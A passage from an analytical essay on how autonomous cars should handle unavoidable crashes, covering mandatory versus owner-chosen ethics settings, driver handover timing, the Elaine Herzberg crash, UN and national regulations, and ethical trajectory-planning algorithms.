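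Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose would probably sell the most cars. In the UK, 67.8 per cent of participants were willing to buy under at least one of two rules, saving the occupants or saving the most lives, which is more than either rule attracted alone. But the question about each rule assumed that all cars would follow it. Someone who would buy a car if every car saved the most lives might not want one if she had to walk among cars that protected their occupants. The survey is therefore a reason to worry about a mandatory rule, but it doesn't show that letting buyers choose would do better.

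### A compulsory default

Formosa recommends a mandatory default with limited user control, which mixes personal and mandatory settings. He draws on research into "choice architecture", or how the presentation of options affects which one people pick.

In the invented region, a default that owners could change could preserve most of the benefit of a common rule. If the default minimised deaths and one owner in ten switched to self-protection, the average risk would be 1.2 in 1,000. But Johanna would still have the same reason to switch. The default would work only as long as most owners kept it, and a newspaper article explaining how to switch might be enough to change that.

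How well the mixture works therefore depends on what users may change. If they may only accept more risk to themselves to protect others, the prisoner's dilemma can't return. But that option offers nothing to people who won't buy because they want more protection for themselves. Letting them choose that protection might persuade them to buy, but it would also allow the extra deaths that the common rule was meant to prevent. Choosing between these versions requires an estimate of how many people would actually refuse to buy, and existing surveys can't provide one.

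### No settings at all

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, arguing that cars should have no pre-programmed rule for choosing one human life over another. He accepts that a mandatory rule would save the most lives, but thinks it would do too much moral damage. He considers personal settings even worse, because he expects most people to choose selfish ones, which would be unfair to everyone else and cause the most deaths.

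He objects that a mandatory rule would let the state take over a moral decision from individuals when lives were at stake. The state would also use the people it sacrificed merely as means, he says, and this would be wrong even if humans did the choosing instead of a machine. He imagines an ethics committee that can freeze time just before a crash and deliberate as long as it likes about whom the car should hit. The committee would still be deciding people's deaths without consulting them. A popular vote wouldn't justify the rule, in his view, because majorities can be wrong.

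The committee can't avoid the problem by declining to decide, because when time starts again, the car will still hit somebody, and nobody will have consulted that person either. If nothing can stop the crash, the lack of consent counts equally against every outcome.

Bracanović also argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, should oppose a mandatory rule. He borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which five patients each need a different organ, and killing a healthy man who has come to the hospital for routine tests would save all five. Utilitarians can reject killing him because people who heard about it would become afraid of hospitals. They can reject John Harris's "survival lottery," in which a computer picks healthy people at random to die for their organs, for the same reason. Bracanović thinks a mandatory rule would also make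 people afraid, and that the fear would be more widespread because almost everyone uses the roads.

Bracanović considers the reply that ordinary crashes don't keep people indoors, and that a rule which made crashes less deadly might reassure them. He answers that better odds wouldn't make people accept the lottery either. But a surgeon who leaves the man in room 306 alone kills nobody, whereas a car in an unavoidable-crash dilemma, like Foot's tram driver, will injure someone whichever way it steers. People may be horrified by the lottery because it endangers someone who was safe. Whether they would feel the same about the car is an empirical question, which Bracanović says he isn't trying to answer.

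His worry seems better founded if the rule goes beyond counting people. He imagines a "MES 2.0" that also considers their health, age, profession, number of children and criminal record. The state would have to collect this information about everyone and might be unable to explain how the software used it. Gogoll and Müller's maxim doesn't obviously rule this out, since a parent's death also harms the children. A legislature that wanted a mandatory rule could avoid the problem by forbidding cars to use such information.

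Bracanović says cars without ethics settings would cause fewer deaths than cars with personal settings, but this depends on how they behave in a crash. If they picked a path at random, the invented region would have 2,000 deaths a year, halfway between the two extremes. If they always braked in their lane and the three pedestrians were always in front, it would have 3,000, the same as with selfish cars.

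Braking in lane is nonetheless a serious proposal. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking, not evasive action, should be the default in crash scenarios. He notes that philosophers have never agreed on why someone may turn a trolley towards one person but may not push a man off a footbridge. One response is to give up the belief that turning the trolley is permissible, as Thomson eventually did. For cars, this would rule out steering into someone else. The car could follow such a rule without counting or comparing lives, which should satisfy Bracanović. But it would still be one rule for every car, and it would put the danger on whoever was in the lane.

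The software also distributes the risk of harm long before a dilemma arises. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, the software sets how much room to leave on each side, and it makes such adjustments thousands of times a day. Moving towards the cyclist makes the occupants a little safer and the cyclist a little less safe. Hölzer warns that a system that reduces the total number of crashes may still shift danger from occupants to people outside the car.

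Bracanović himself quotes an example of how large this effect could be from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Two companies sell cars that prevent 80 per cent of road deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, while the other's split them nine to one in favour of their passengers. Out of every 1,000 deaths, the first company would still leave 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians dead. The second would leave 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians dead, so buyers would flock to it.

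Small differences in speed, following distance and lane position could produce these results without either company having a rule about whom to kill, and perhaps without any engineer intending them. A law that banned ethics settings would therefore leave both companies' cars on sale. To discover the difference, a regulator would have to count the deaths inside and outside each company's cars and compare the two companies.

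## Handing control back to a person

All the rules discussed so far require somebody to decide in advance what the car will do. Another proposal is to let a person choose at the time, so that the software doesn't need a presumption about what the driver would choose. If Helen is in the car, she can make the choice herself, and nobody needs a knob, a poll or an ethics bot to work out what she would want.

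The proposal can mean any of three arrangements:

1. In an emergency handover, the car returns control to the person in the seat when it detects that a crash is coming.
2. In a planned handover, the car issues a takeover request several seconds before it reaches something it can't deal with, and keeps driving until the person responds.
3. In remote approval, somebody outside the car accepts or rejects the manoeuvres that it proposes.

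The Oxford Uehiro Centre doubted that a person would have time to choose. Whether she would depends on how much time is left before the impact and how long she needs to take over.

### Too late to hand over

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second and reaches a hazard 25 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. If a person needs two to three seconds to take over, the car travels 28 to 42 metres in that time, so it hits the hazard before she has control.

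The software could have stopped the car without her help, in about 15 metres on the dry-road figures used earlier. The dilemma arose only when the car handed over control, and the crash became unavoidable because the car waited for her to decide.

In a true dilemma, the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, which limits the time available. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the longest time that a car can have before it reaches a stationary obstacle that it can't stop for:

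$$T = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

With the same braking delay $t$ and deceleration $a$ as before, the result is 1.1 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.9 seconds at 100 km/h and 2.5 seconds at 130 km/h. With more time, the car could stop. Helen's 1.1 seconds in the tunnel are well below the limit for her speed.

A slippery road allows more time. If the deceleration falls to 4 m/s², the limit at 100 km/h rises to 3.7 seconds, but the poor grip also restricts steering, so the driver has fewer options. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. A lorry approaching from behind can hit a car that has already stopped, and the driver might see it coming for longer.

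### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request to the person's first effective control input or, in studies without a request, from the event that should have made the driver act. The 520 average times, from different experimental conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

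People respond faster when they have less time. In urgent conditions, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants had to react as fast as possible, the mean response time was 2.25 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 62 metres in that time. At that speed, a stationary obstacle has to be within 54 metres to create a dilemma, so the average participant would have hit it before responding.

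These averages probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. They leave out participants who never reacted, and in many experiments people took over more than once, with the second attempt about a second faster than the first. Almost all the studies used simulators, though, where people may have reacted more slowly because they weren't in danger. Zhang and colleagues warn that the risk of a crash depends on the slowest drivers, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and that their figures can't establish how much notice is safe.

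Distraction can also delay a takeover, depending on what the driver is doing. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers by Zhang and colleagues, sorts distractions by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Holding a device such as a phone had the largest effect, adding an average of 1.33 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 18 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds, and listening or thinking hard had no clear effect. One explanation is that moving a hand from the phone to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request.

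Takeover time ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that was sensible, so it probably understates the time needed to make a moral choice. Several studies found that hurried drivers braked or swerved dangerously. Having to consider other road users raised the estimated time in a typical urgent case from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds, and deciding which of two people to endanger would presumably take longer than checking whether the next lane is free. Even in Sütfeld's simulator, where participants only had to press a key, a one-second limit led many of them to guess.

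A handover is more likely to succeed when the driver has more notice. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, ten seconds is enough.

### Ten seconds' notice

International rules also set ten seconds as the minimum time a car must wait for its driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which predates the broader UN rules of 2026, covers automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems that steer and control speed within a lane at up to 130 km/h. The driver may switch one on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. Helen couldn't lawfully use one on Millar's single-lane mountain road and would have to drive herself.

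On a motorway, a handover works as follows:

1. While the system drives, it checks that the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened and is available to take over. It needs at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, from the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, it warns her, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.
2. The system also issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, when it is about to reach its limits. If it knows of the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must leave enough time to stop before the event if nobody responds. If the event is unexpected, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.
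3. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or a similar physical signal.
4. The system keeps driving until the driver takes over, for example by holding the wheel and looking at the road.
5. If she doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless something has failed severely. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and stops in the safest place it can reach.

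At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the usual maximum deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The request to take over must therefore come more than half a kilometre before a planned exit.

A separate procedure covers imminent collisions. If avoiding one would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself. It brakes as hard as necessary and may also swerve. It may cross a lane marking only if this is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking and doesn't cause it to hit anyone else. Any stationary obstacle that full braking can't avoid falls under this procedure, so the regulation requires the software to act in the last seconds rather than hand over control and wait for the driver.

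The driver may try to intervene anyway. Her steering normally overrides the system, but the regulation lets a manufacturer delay the switch to manual control until the danger has passed. The system may also weaken or ignore her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Suppose Helen sees a stranded motorist in her lane and steers towards the crash barrier to avoid hitting him. Her car may lawfully ignore her steering, even though it shows what she wants and nobody has to presume it.

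A takeover request also doesn't remove the need for a rule, because the car has to act while it waits for an answer and if none comes. If Helen has fainted, the software can't treat her silence as a decision to stay in lane.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over if it made a mistake.

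According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on the crash, the car was travelling at 69 km/h and detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when she was 115 metres away. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, predicting a different path for her each time. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had set emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour. It relied on the operator to brake but had not designed the system to alert her.

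Braking could have prevented this crash, so it was not an unavoidable-crash dilemma. A car at that speed can stop in about 27 metres, and the software had detected Herzberg at four times that distance. Even with 1.3 seconds left, full braking would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 20 km/h, on the same assumptions about the brakes.

Vasquez did almost nothing to prevent the crash. A camera showed her looking down for 5.3 seconds and looking up half a second before the impact. She turned the wheel less than a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked less than a second after. In the 22 minutes before the crash, she had looked down 166 times, for nearly a third of that time. Records indicated that a television show was streaming to her phone, but she told investigators she had been checking the system's messages on a screen in the car. The Tempe police called the crash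 "entirely avoidable" and faulted Vasquez.

A year later, the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

If the car had issued a takeover request when its software first called for braking, Vasquez would have had 1.3 seconds to respond, about a second less than drivers needed on average in urgent experiments. A request when the car first detected Herzberg would probably have saved her, because an average response would have left Vasquez 3.75 seconds and 72 metres in which to brake. But a car that sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't yet classify would sound so many that its operator would learn to ignore them.

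### The moral crumple zone

Such arrangements can leave people in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator takes the blame when a system over which she had only limited control fails, and this protects the technology and the company that built it from scrutiny.

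One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, now flying by hand with unreliable readings, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but only after an abrupt handover in conditions the automation couldn't handle.

Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had accepted a job watching the road, and an attentive person would have had several seconds to act. In its final report in 2019, the safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut its crews from two people to one, and some employees had reportedly warned managers that a person alone would struggle to stay alert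 for hours. Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is partly at fault. Vasquez may deserve some of the blame, but it could still be wrong that prosecutors charged only her.

An emergency handover would put ordinary drivers in a much worse position than hers. Suppose Helen's car returns control to her one second before it hits the child. A record of who was in control at impact would show Helen, although the software set the speed and lane and kept control until it was too late for anyone to brake. American regulators anticipated this problem and, since 2021, have required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

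An emergency handover is still premeditated, because the company programs the car in advance to give up control at that moment. A defender might reply that the handover brings back the driver's reflex, which Lin contrasts with a programmer's script. But the company knows roughly how drivers will react, because researchers have measured it. If most of them freeze, the company has in effect chosen that the car will drive on.

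### When the law expects a person to act

German law has dealt with this problem at level 3 since 2017. The driver may turn away from the road while the system drives, but she is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over. She must resume control without delay when the system signals her to, or when she notices, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

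The duty to respond to a request is reasonably clear. In German law, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so a driver who takes three seconds to put down a book has not necessarily broken the rule. The duty to notice obvious problems without a request is harder to reconcile with the permission to look away. Helen would probably notice a blizzard while watching a film, but she might well miss faded lane markings. If a court later decided that she should have seen them, she would be blamed for missing a danger that the car's sensors had also missed.

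Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge and has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If an approved system speeds or drives dangerously, the regulator deals with the company responsible for it. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and her immunity ends if she fails to take control within the time a takeover request allows. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

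The British rule responds well to Elish's worry because it makes a person's criminal liability depend on whether she had notice. It also suits the technology, since the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a system approved under the UN regulation as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". But immunity doesn't settle what the car should do in a crash or give Helen any influence over the choice. If the car must hit one of two people before she can take over, she hasn't made the decision or committed an offence.

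### Someone in a control room

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to ask, so its operator may employ people to help remotely. Germany made this a legal role in 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that the law requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve certain manoeuvres. The paper compares the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch.

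Most of the supervisor's work begins after the danger has passed. When the vehicle reaches its limits, it stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights. It can then propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the only way round it is over an empty pavement. The supervisor can check the camera images for pedestrians and take a minute to decide.

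The German act also limits the supervisor's authority. According to Kriebitz and colleagues, the vehicle must be able to counteract an instruction that would endanger other road users. The supervisor isn't presumed to be right, just as Helen isn't when she takes the wheel in an emergency. If the supervisor approves the route over the pavement and a child then steps out of a doorway, the car should stop.

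Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, described a similar division of work in 2024. When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual lane closure, it can send a question to a staff member, who sees the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car remains in control throughout and may reject the suggestion.

A remote worker in a control room couldn't respond in time to settle the tunnel problem. The worker needs as long to react as a driver does, and must also wait for the video to arrive and the answer to travel back. If the connection adds 0.4 seconds to a 2.25-second response, a car at 50 km/h covers 37 metres before it receives the answer. The worker may also be dealing with another car, and can't feel the road or look over a shoulder.

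Remote approval involves a human but doesn't leave the choice to the person in the car. The remote worker follows the company's instructions, and the passenger may not even know that the car has sent a request for help.

### Mercedes and BMW withdraw

Planned handovers depend on cars that can do all the driving until they need a person, but in 2026 two of the best-known makers of such cars stopped offering them in their flagship models. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced an option that let drivers in Germany turn to other activities in traffic moving at up to 60 km/h. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW would drop this option from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes had already removed its own from the revised S-Class.

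BMWBlog, an enthusiasts' site, quotes BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, as saying that demand was too low for the company to make a profit: "That’s why we no longer have a level 3 offer". He added that BMW would pursue higher levels again when they made business sense. BMW Group's *The new BMW 7 Series*, the press release for the car's April 2026 launch, describes level 2 assistance, including hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h.

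The confirmation from Mercedes is less direct. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* also reports that the revised car no longer comes with level 3. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes said it changed course in the United States after reassessing the regulations and the system's value to customers. American buyers could use the level 3 system only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). In its press material for the new S-Class, Mercedes-Benz (2026) reminds buyers that its assistance systems "do not relieve you of your responsibility as the driver".

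None of these statements suggests that handovers proved dangerous. The product was expensive and did little. BMW's option cost more than €5,000 and didn't work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. Its level 2 system for another model costs €1,450 and works at more than twice the speed.

Still, the change affects who answers for a crash. A level 3 customer could read until the car signalled her to take over. With level 2, she remains the driver and can't count on a warning. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Zhang and colleagues estimated that drivers in urgent situations take over in 1.62 seconds on average at level 2, compared with 2.15 seconds at higher levels. At 130 km/h, the car covers 58 metres in 1.62 seconds. The level 2 driver has much the same task as Vasquez had, but without pay or training.

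### A choice or a reflex

A handover can leave a moral choice to a person if she has time to understand the situation, knows who is at risk and can still change what happens. These conditions are easiest to meet well before a crash. Suppose Helen's car asks her to take over half a kilometre before some roadworks. She sees people working behind a row of cones, and she can pass them at 100 km/h or slow to 50. Slowing adds a minute to her trip and makes the workers much safer. That decision is hers, and it would be fair to hold her responsible if she sped past and hit someone. It would also be fair to hold a technical supervisor responsible if she sent a stationary car over a pavement without looking at the pictures from the car and it hit someone.

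Suppose Helen takes the wheel four seconds after the car's request to take over, and a worker steps into her lane a second later. She is legally driving, but she may not yet know what is beside her. The United Nations regulation requires the car to store data on interactions between the system and the driver, which can help a court establish when the request came and when she took over. The court would also have to ask what she could have seen and done in the second she had, because having her hands on the wheel doesn't prove she chose to hit the worker.

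If the car handed control to Helen in the tunnel, she would probably not respond at all, or at best react by reflex. The car's path would then depend on what the software had done before the handover and what it was programmed to do if she failed to act. Helen would be held responsible for a choice the engineers had made.

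## How driving software handles a collision it cannot prevent

If Helen can't act in time, the car's software picks the path. A conventional automated driving system does this in four stages:

1. Perception software turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects. Each has a position, a speed, a category such as "pedestrian", and a degree of confidence.
2. Prediction software estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds.
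3. The trajectory planner generates possible paths for the car, works out a cost for each and picks the cheapest.
4. Control software turns that path into braking and steering.

The whole sequence repeats many times a second, so the car doesn't make one decision about a crash and then carry it out.

A moral weight would most obviously go in the cost function. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), engineers mostly write ethical requirements into cars as cost functions, constraints or decision rules. A constraint excludes a path regardless of how the cost function rates it. The UN regulation on lane keeping works this way when it forbids the car to leave its lane unless that is at least as safe as braking. Helen's car could not take a path excluded by such a constraint, however much value she put on the child's life.

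Moral choices can also enter earlier, where they are harder to spot. The car can't take a path that the planner never generated, so engineers limit its options when they decide which paths the planner generates. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because of their size, and that perception software may miss people from groups that are rare in its training data. A planner that gives all lives equal weight will still protect a child less well if the perception software detects the child late.

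### The same setting, different conduct

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car with one occupant, and the planner has two paths left.

| Path | Pedestrian's risk of death | Occupant's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the occupant's life, like the position of the continuous ethical knob. The cost of a path is

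$$C = w \times \text{occupant's risk} + (1-w) \times \text{pedestrian's risk}$$

Braking has an expected harm of $0.01w + 0.30(1-w)$, and swerving has an expected harm of $0.15w + 0.02(1-w)$. The expected harm of swerving is lower when $0.14w < 0.28(1-w)$, or when $w$ is below 2/3. The car therefore swerves unless it is set to weight the occupant's life at least twice as heavily as the pedestrian's.

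Now suppose the perception software is only 50 per cent sure that the pedestrian exists. It may have detected a person, or only a shadow. Both of the pedestrian's risks halve, to 0.15 and 0.01, while the wall is as hard as before. Swerving is now cheaper only when $w$ is below 1/2. If $q$ is the software's confidence that somebody is there, the threshold is

$$w < \frac{0.28q}{0.14 + 0.28q}$$

If Helen has set $w$ to 0.6, her car swerves only when $q$ is above 0.75. On a clear afternoon, $q$ is 0.95, so the car swerves and hits the wall. On a wet night, $q$ is 0.6, so it brakes and hits the pedestrian. Helen's setting is the same in both cases, and there is a real person in the road each time.

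This isn't a fault in the arithmetic, since most people would want better evidence before driving into a wall to avoid what might be only a shadow. But it means Helen can't tell from a setting what her car will do. Two manufacturers could offer her the same control with the same numbers, and their cars would behave differently because one had better cameras.

The confidence figure may also be wrong. Suppose that when the software reports 50 per cent, a person is there 80 per cent of the time. With $q$ at 0.8, the threshold is about 0.62, so Helen's setting of 0.6 calls for a swerve. Her car would brake anyway, because it uses the reported 50 per cent. Anyone investigating the crash would have to check the perception software's accuracy before concluding whether the car had followed her wishes.

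### A planner with five principles

Real planning software has to compare many paths and many road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes an algorithm that makes these comparisons using explicit ethical principles. The three researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, wanted to distribute risk fairly among everybody on the road.

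They define a person's risk as the probability $p$ of a collision multiplied by the harm $H$ that it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a road user's velocity. When A and B collide, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their paths. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The researchers used American crash records to convert such changes into the probability of a serious injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, sex and other personal characteristics on purpose.

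The planner then works as follows:

1. It generates many paths and calculates every road user's risk on each of them.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car may use it only if no better level has any paths left. A car stuck behind cyclists, for instance, must stay there if overtaking would exceed the limit.
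3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level. Normally this cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no valid path remains, as in an unavoidable-crash dilemma, only risk counts.
4. It carries out the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

The maximum acceptable risk is one of the five principles. The other four make up the cost of risk:

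$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$, the Bayes principle, is the average risk of everyone involved. Keeping it low keeps the total low.
- $J_E$, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between one road user and another.
- $J_M$, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer on the path, however unlikely. The researchers raise it to a power, which they can adjust to make up for ignoring the odds.
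- $J_R$, the responsibility principle, reduces the share of the Bayes average that comes from people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. It never removes anybody's share completely.

The principles can conflict. Suppose the pedestrian's 0.02 risk from a swerve in the worked example comes from a 5 per cent chance that the car clips him at a higher speed and a 0.40 probability that he dies if it does. This version counts death as the only harm, leaves out responsibility and doesn't adjust the maximin term.

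| | Brake in lane | Swerve into a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.155 | 0.085 |
| Difference in risk | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0.745 | 0.615 |

The Bayes and equality principles favour swerving, and maximin favours braking. The car swerves if the principles have equal weight, but brakes if maximin counts more than 2.3 times as much as each of the others. Most of the moral question therefore stays open until someone sets the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately don't do. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), partly because its principles can directly conflict.

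Equal weights can also make the car choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Take two paths with the same greatest possible harm. On one, the risks to two people are 0.10 and 0.02, and on the other both face 0.10. The unequal path has an average of 0.06 and a difference of 0.08, which add up to 0.14. The equal path has an average of 0.10 and no difference, so its total is only 0.10 and the car would take it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two road users, it applies whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight, so engineers could avoid it by choosing a lower equality weight.

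A pedestrian's responsibility for the danger affects the calculation much as doubt about whether he exists does. If he ran into the road and the planner discounts his risk by half, it counts that risk as 0.15 instead of 0.30 for braking, and as 0.01 instead of 0.02 for swerving, before it calculates the average. It would use the same figures for a blameless pedestrian if the software were only half sure he was there. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and that a car can't be expected to know everything that bears on blame.

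Researchers ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk, because a collision does them the most harm.

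These results are weaker for total harm in the simulated crashes, where pedestrians and cyclists fared about as well under the selfish planner as under the ethical one. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. That may be right, but a planner that minimises its own estimate of risk can be expected to score well on that estimate. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

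Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights should come from a social consensus, but they also call user choice an important requirement and plan to ask users which weights they prefer. None of these weights would let Helen favor her own safety, because the principles apply the same formulas to everyone's risk. A setting for self-protection would need an extra weight on the occupant's risk. The selfish planner, which the researchers built as a warning, puts all the weight on that risk.

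### Risk from another driver's position

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner should also consider how much other road users know about the car. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and then pulls in. The car has a clear view and calculates that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver hasn't seen it and can't predict what it will do.

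Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for leaving out differences of this kind. They also say it leaves out differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This second criticism seems mistaken, because the planner's formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different velocity changes.

Their own planner calculates an egoistic cost from the car's estimate of its own risk, and an altruistic cost from the risk to others, given what they probably know. The collective cost is the average of the two. The three costs correspond to the three positions of the ethical knob, but here they guide all the car's driving. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the traffic, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let a vehicle pass. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and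 dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't.

Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic setting and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it increased the car's own risk so much. An owner who chose it to make the roads safer would therefore make them more dangerous overall, and would bear most of the added risk herself.

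The researchers had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of what people can predict about a self-driving car are at an early stage. Their percentages refer to estimated risk, and the other vehicles didn't react. In real traffic, a driver surprised by a car in his blind spot may swerve, and the planner would need to predict that.

### Cars without a cost function to edit

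Some driving software doesn't have separate stages that engineers can inspect. In end-to-end driving, a neural network learns to turn camera images and a route directly into motion. *TerraTransfer* (2026), by researchers at the company Applied Intuition and two Californian universities, describes this approach as state of the art on benchmarks and in real-world deployments. Such a network contains a huge number of learned values, but no single one sets how much the occupant's life counts.

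If the network learns by imitating recorded drivers, it may react roughly as a typical driver would. That would be a form of presumed choice, though not Helen's, and the recordings contain few examples of such reactions. *DriveZero* (2026) notes that dangerous deviations and recoveries are rare in driving logs, and that each log shows only what one driver did, even where several actions would have been reasonable.

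Engineers therefore also use reinforcement learning, in which they train the network in simulation with a reward that scores its driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists several ways to steer this training, including constraints against collisions, extra weight on the worst outcomes, and rewards for the driving that people prefer. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds the Bayes and equality principles into the penalties used in training, and compares this "ethical mode" with a "selfish mode" that counts only the car's own risk. Because engineers set the moral weight during training, they would have to train another network if Helen wanted a different weight, or train one that takes her setting as an input.

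While the car is driving, the software in *DriveZero* tries out several actions and scores them using short-term rewards and a learned estimate of what will follow. It replaces the network's first choice if another action scores better by a fixed margin. Engineers could also reintroduce a weight at this stage by including each person's risk in the scores.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes an attempt to learn the moral weights from people. Human raters compared pairs of responses to 200 scenarios in which a collision was imminent. A model turned their choices into a score for each response, with the same kind of formula that Sütfeld and colleagues fitted to choices in their simulator. The developers then trained the driving software until it earned high scores. They had meant one version to minimise casualties, but the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most lives,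 and the software learned to do the same.

They interpret this as a gap between how philosophers define ethics and how people live it. But a rater risks nothing by rewarding a simulated car for sacrificing itself, and many people in Bonnefon's surveys approved of such cars but didn't want to buy one. A manufacturer that used this method would give Helen a car that follows the preferences of people who won't ride in it.

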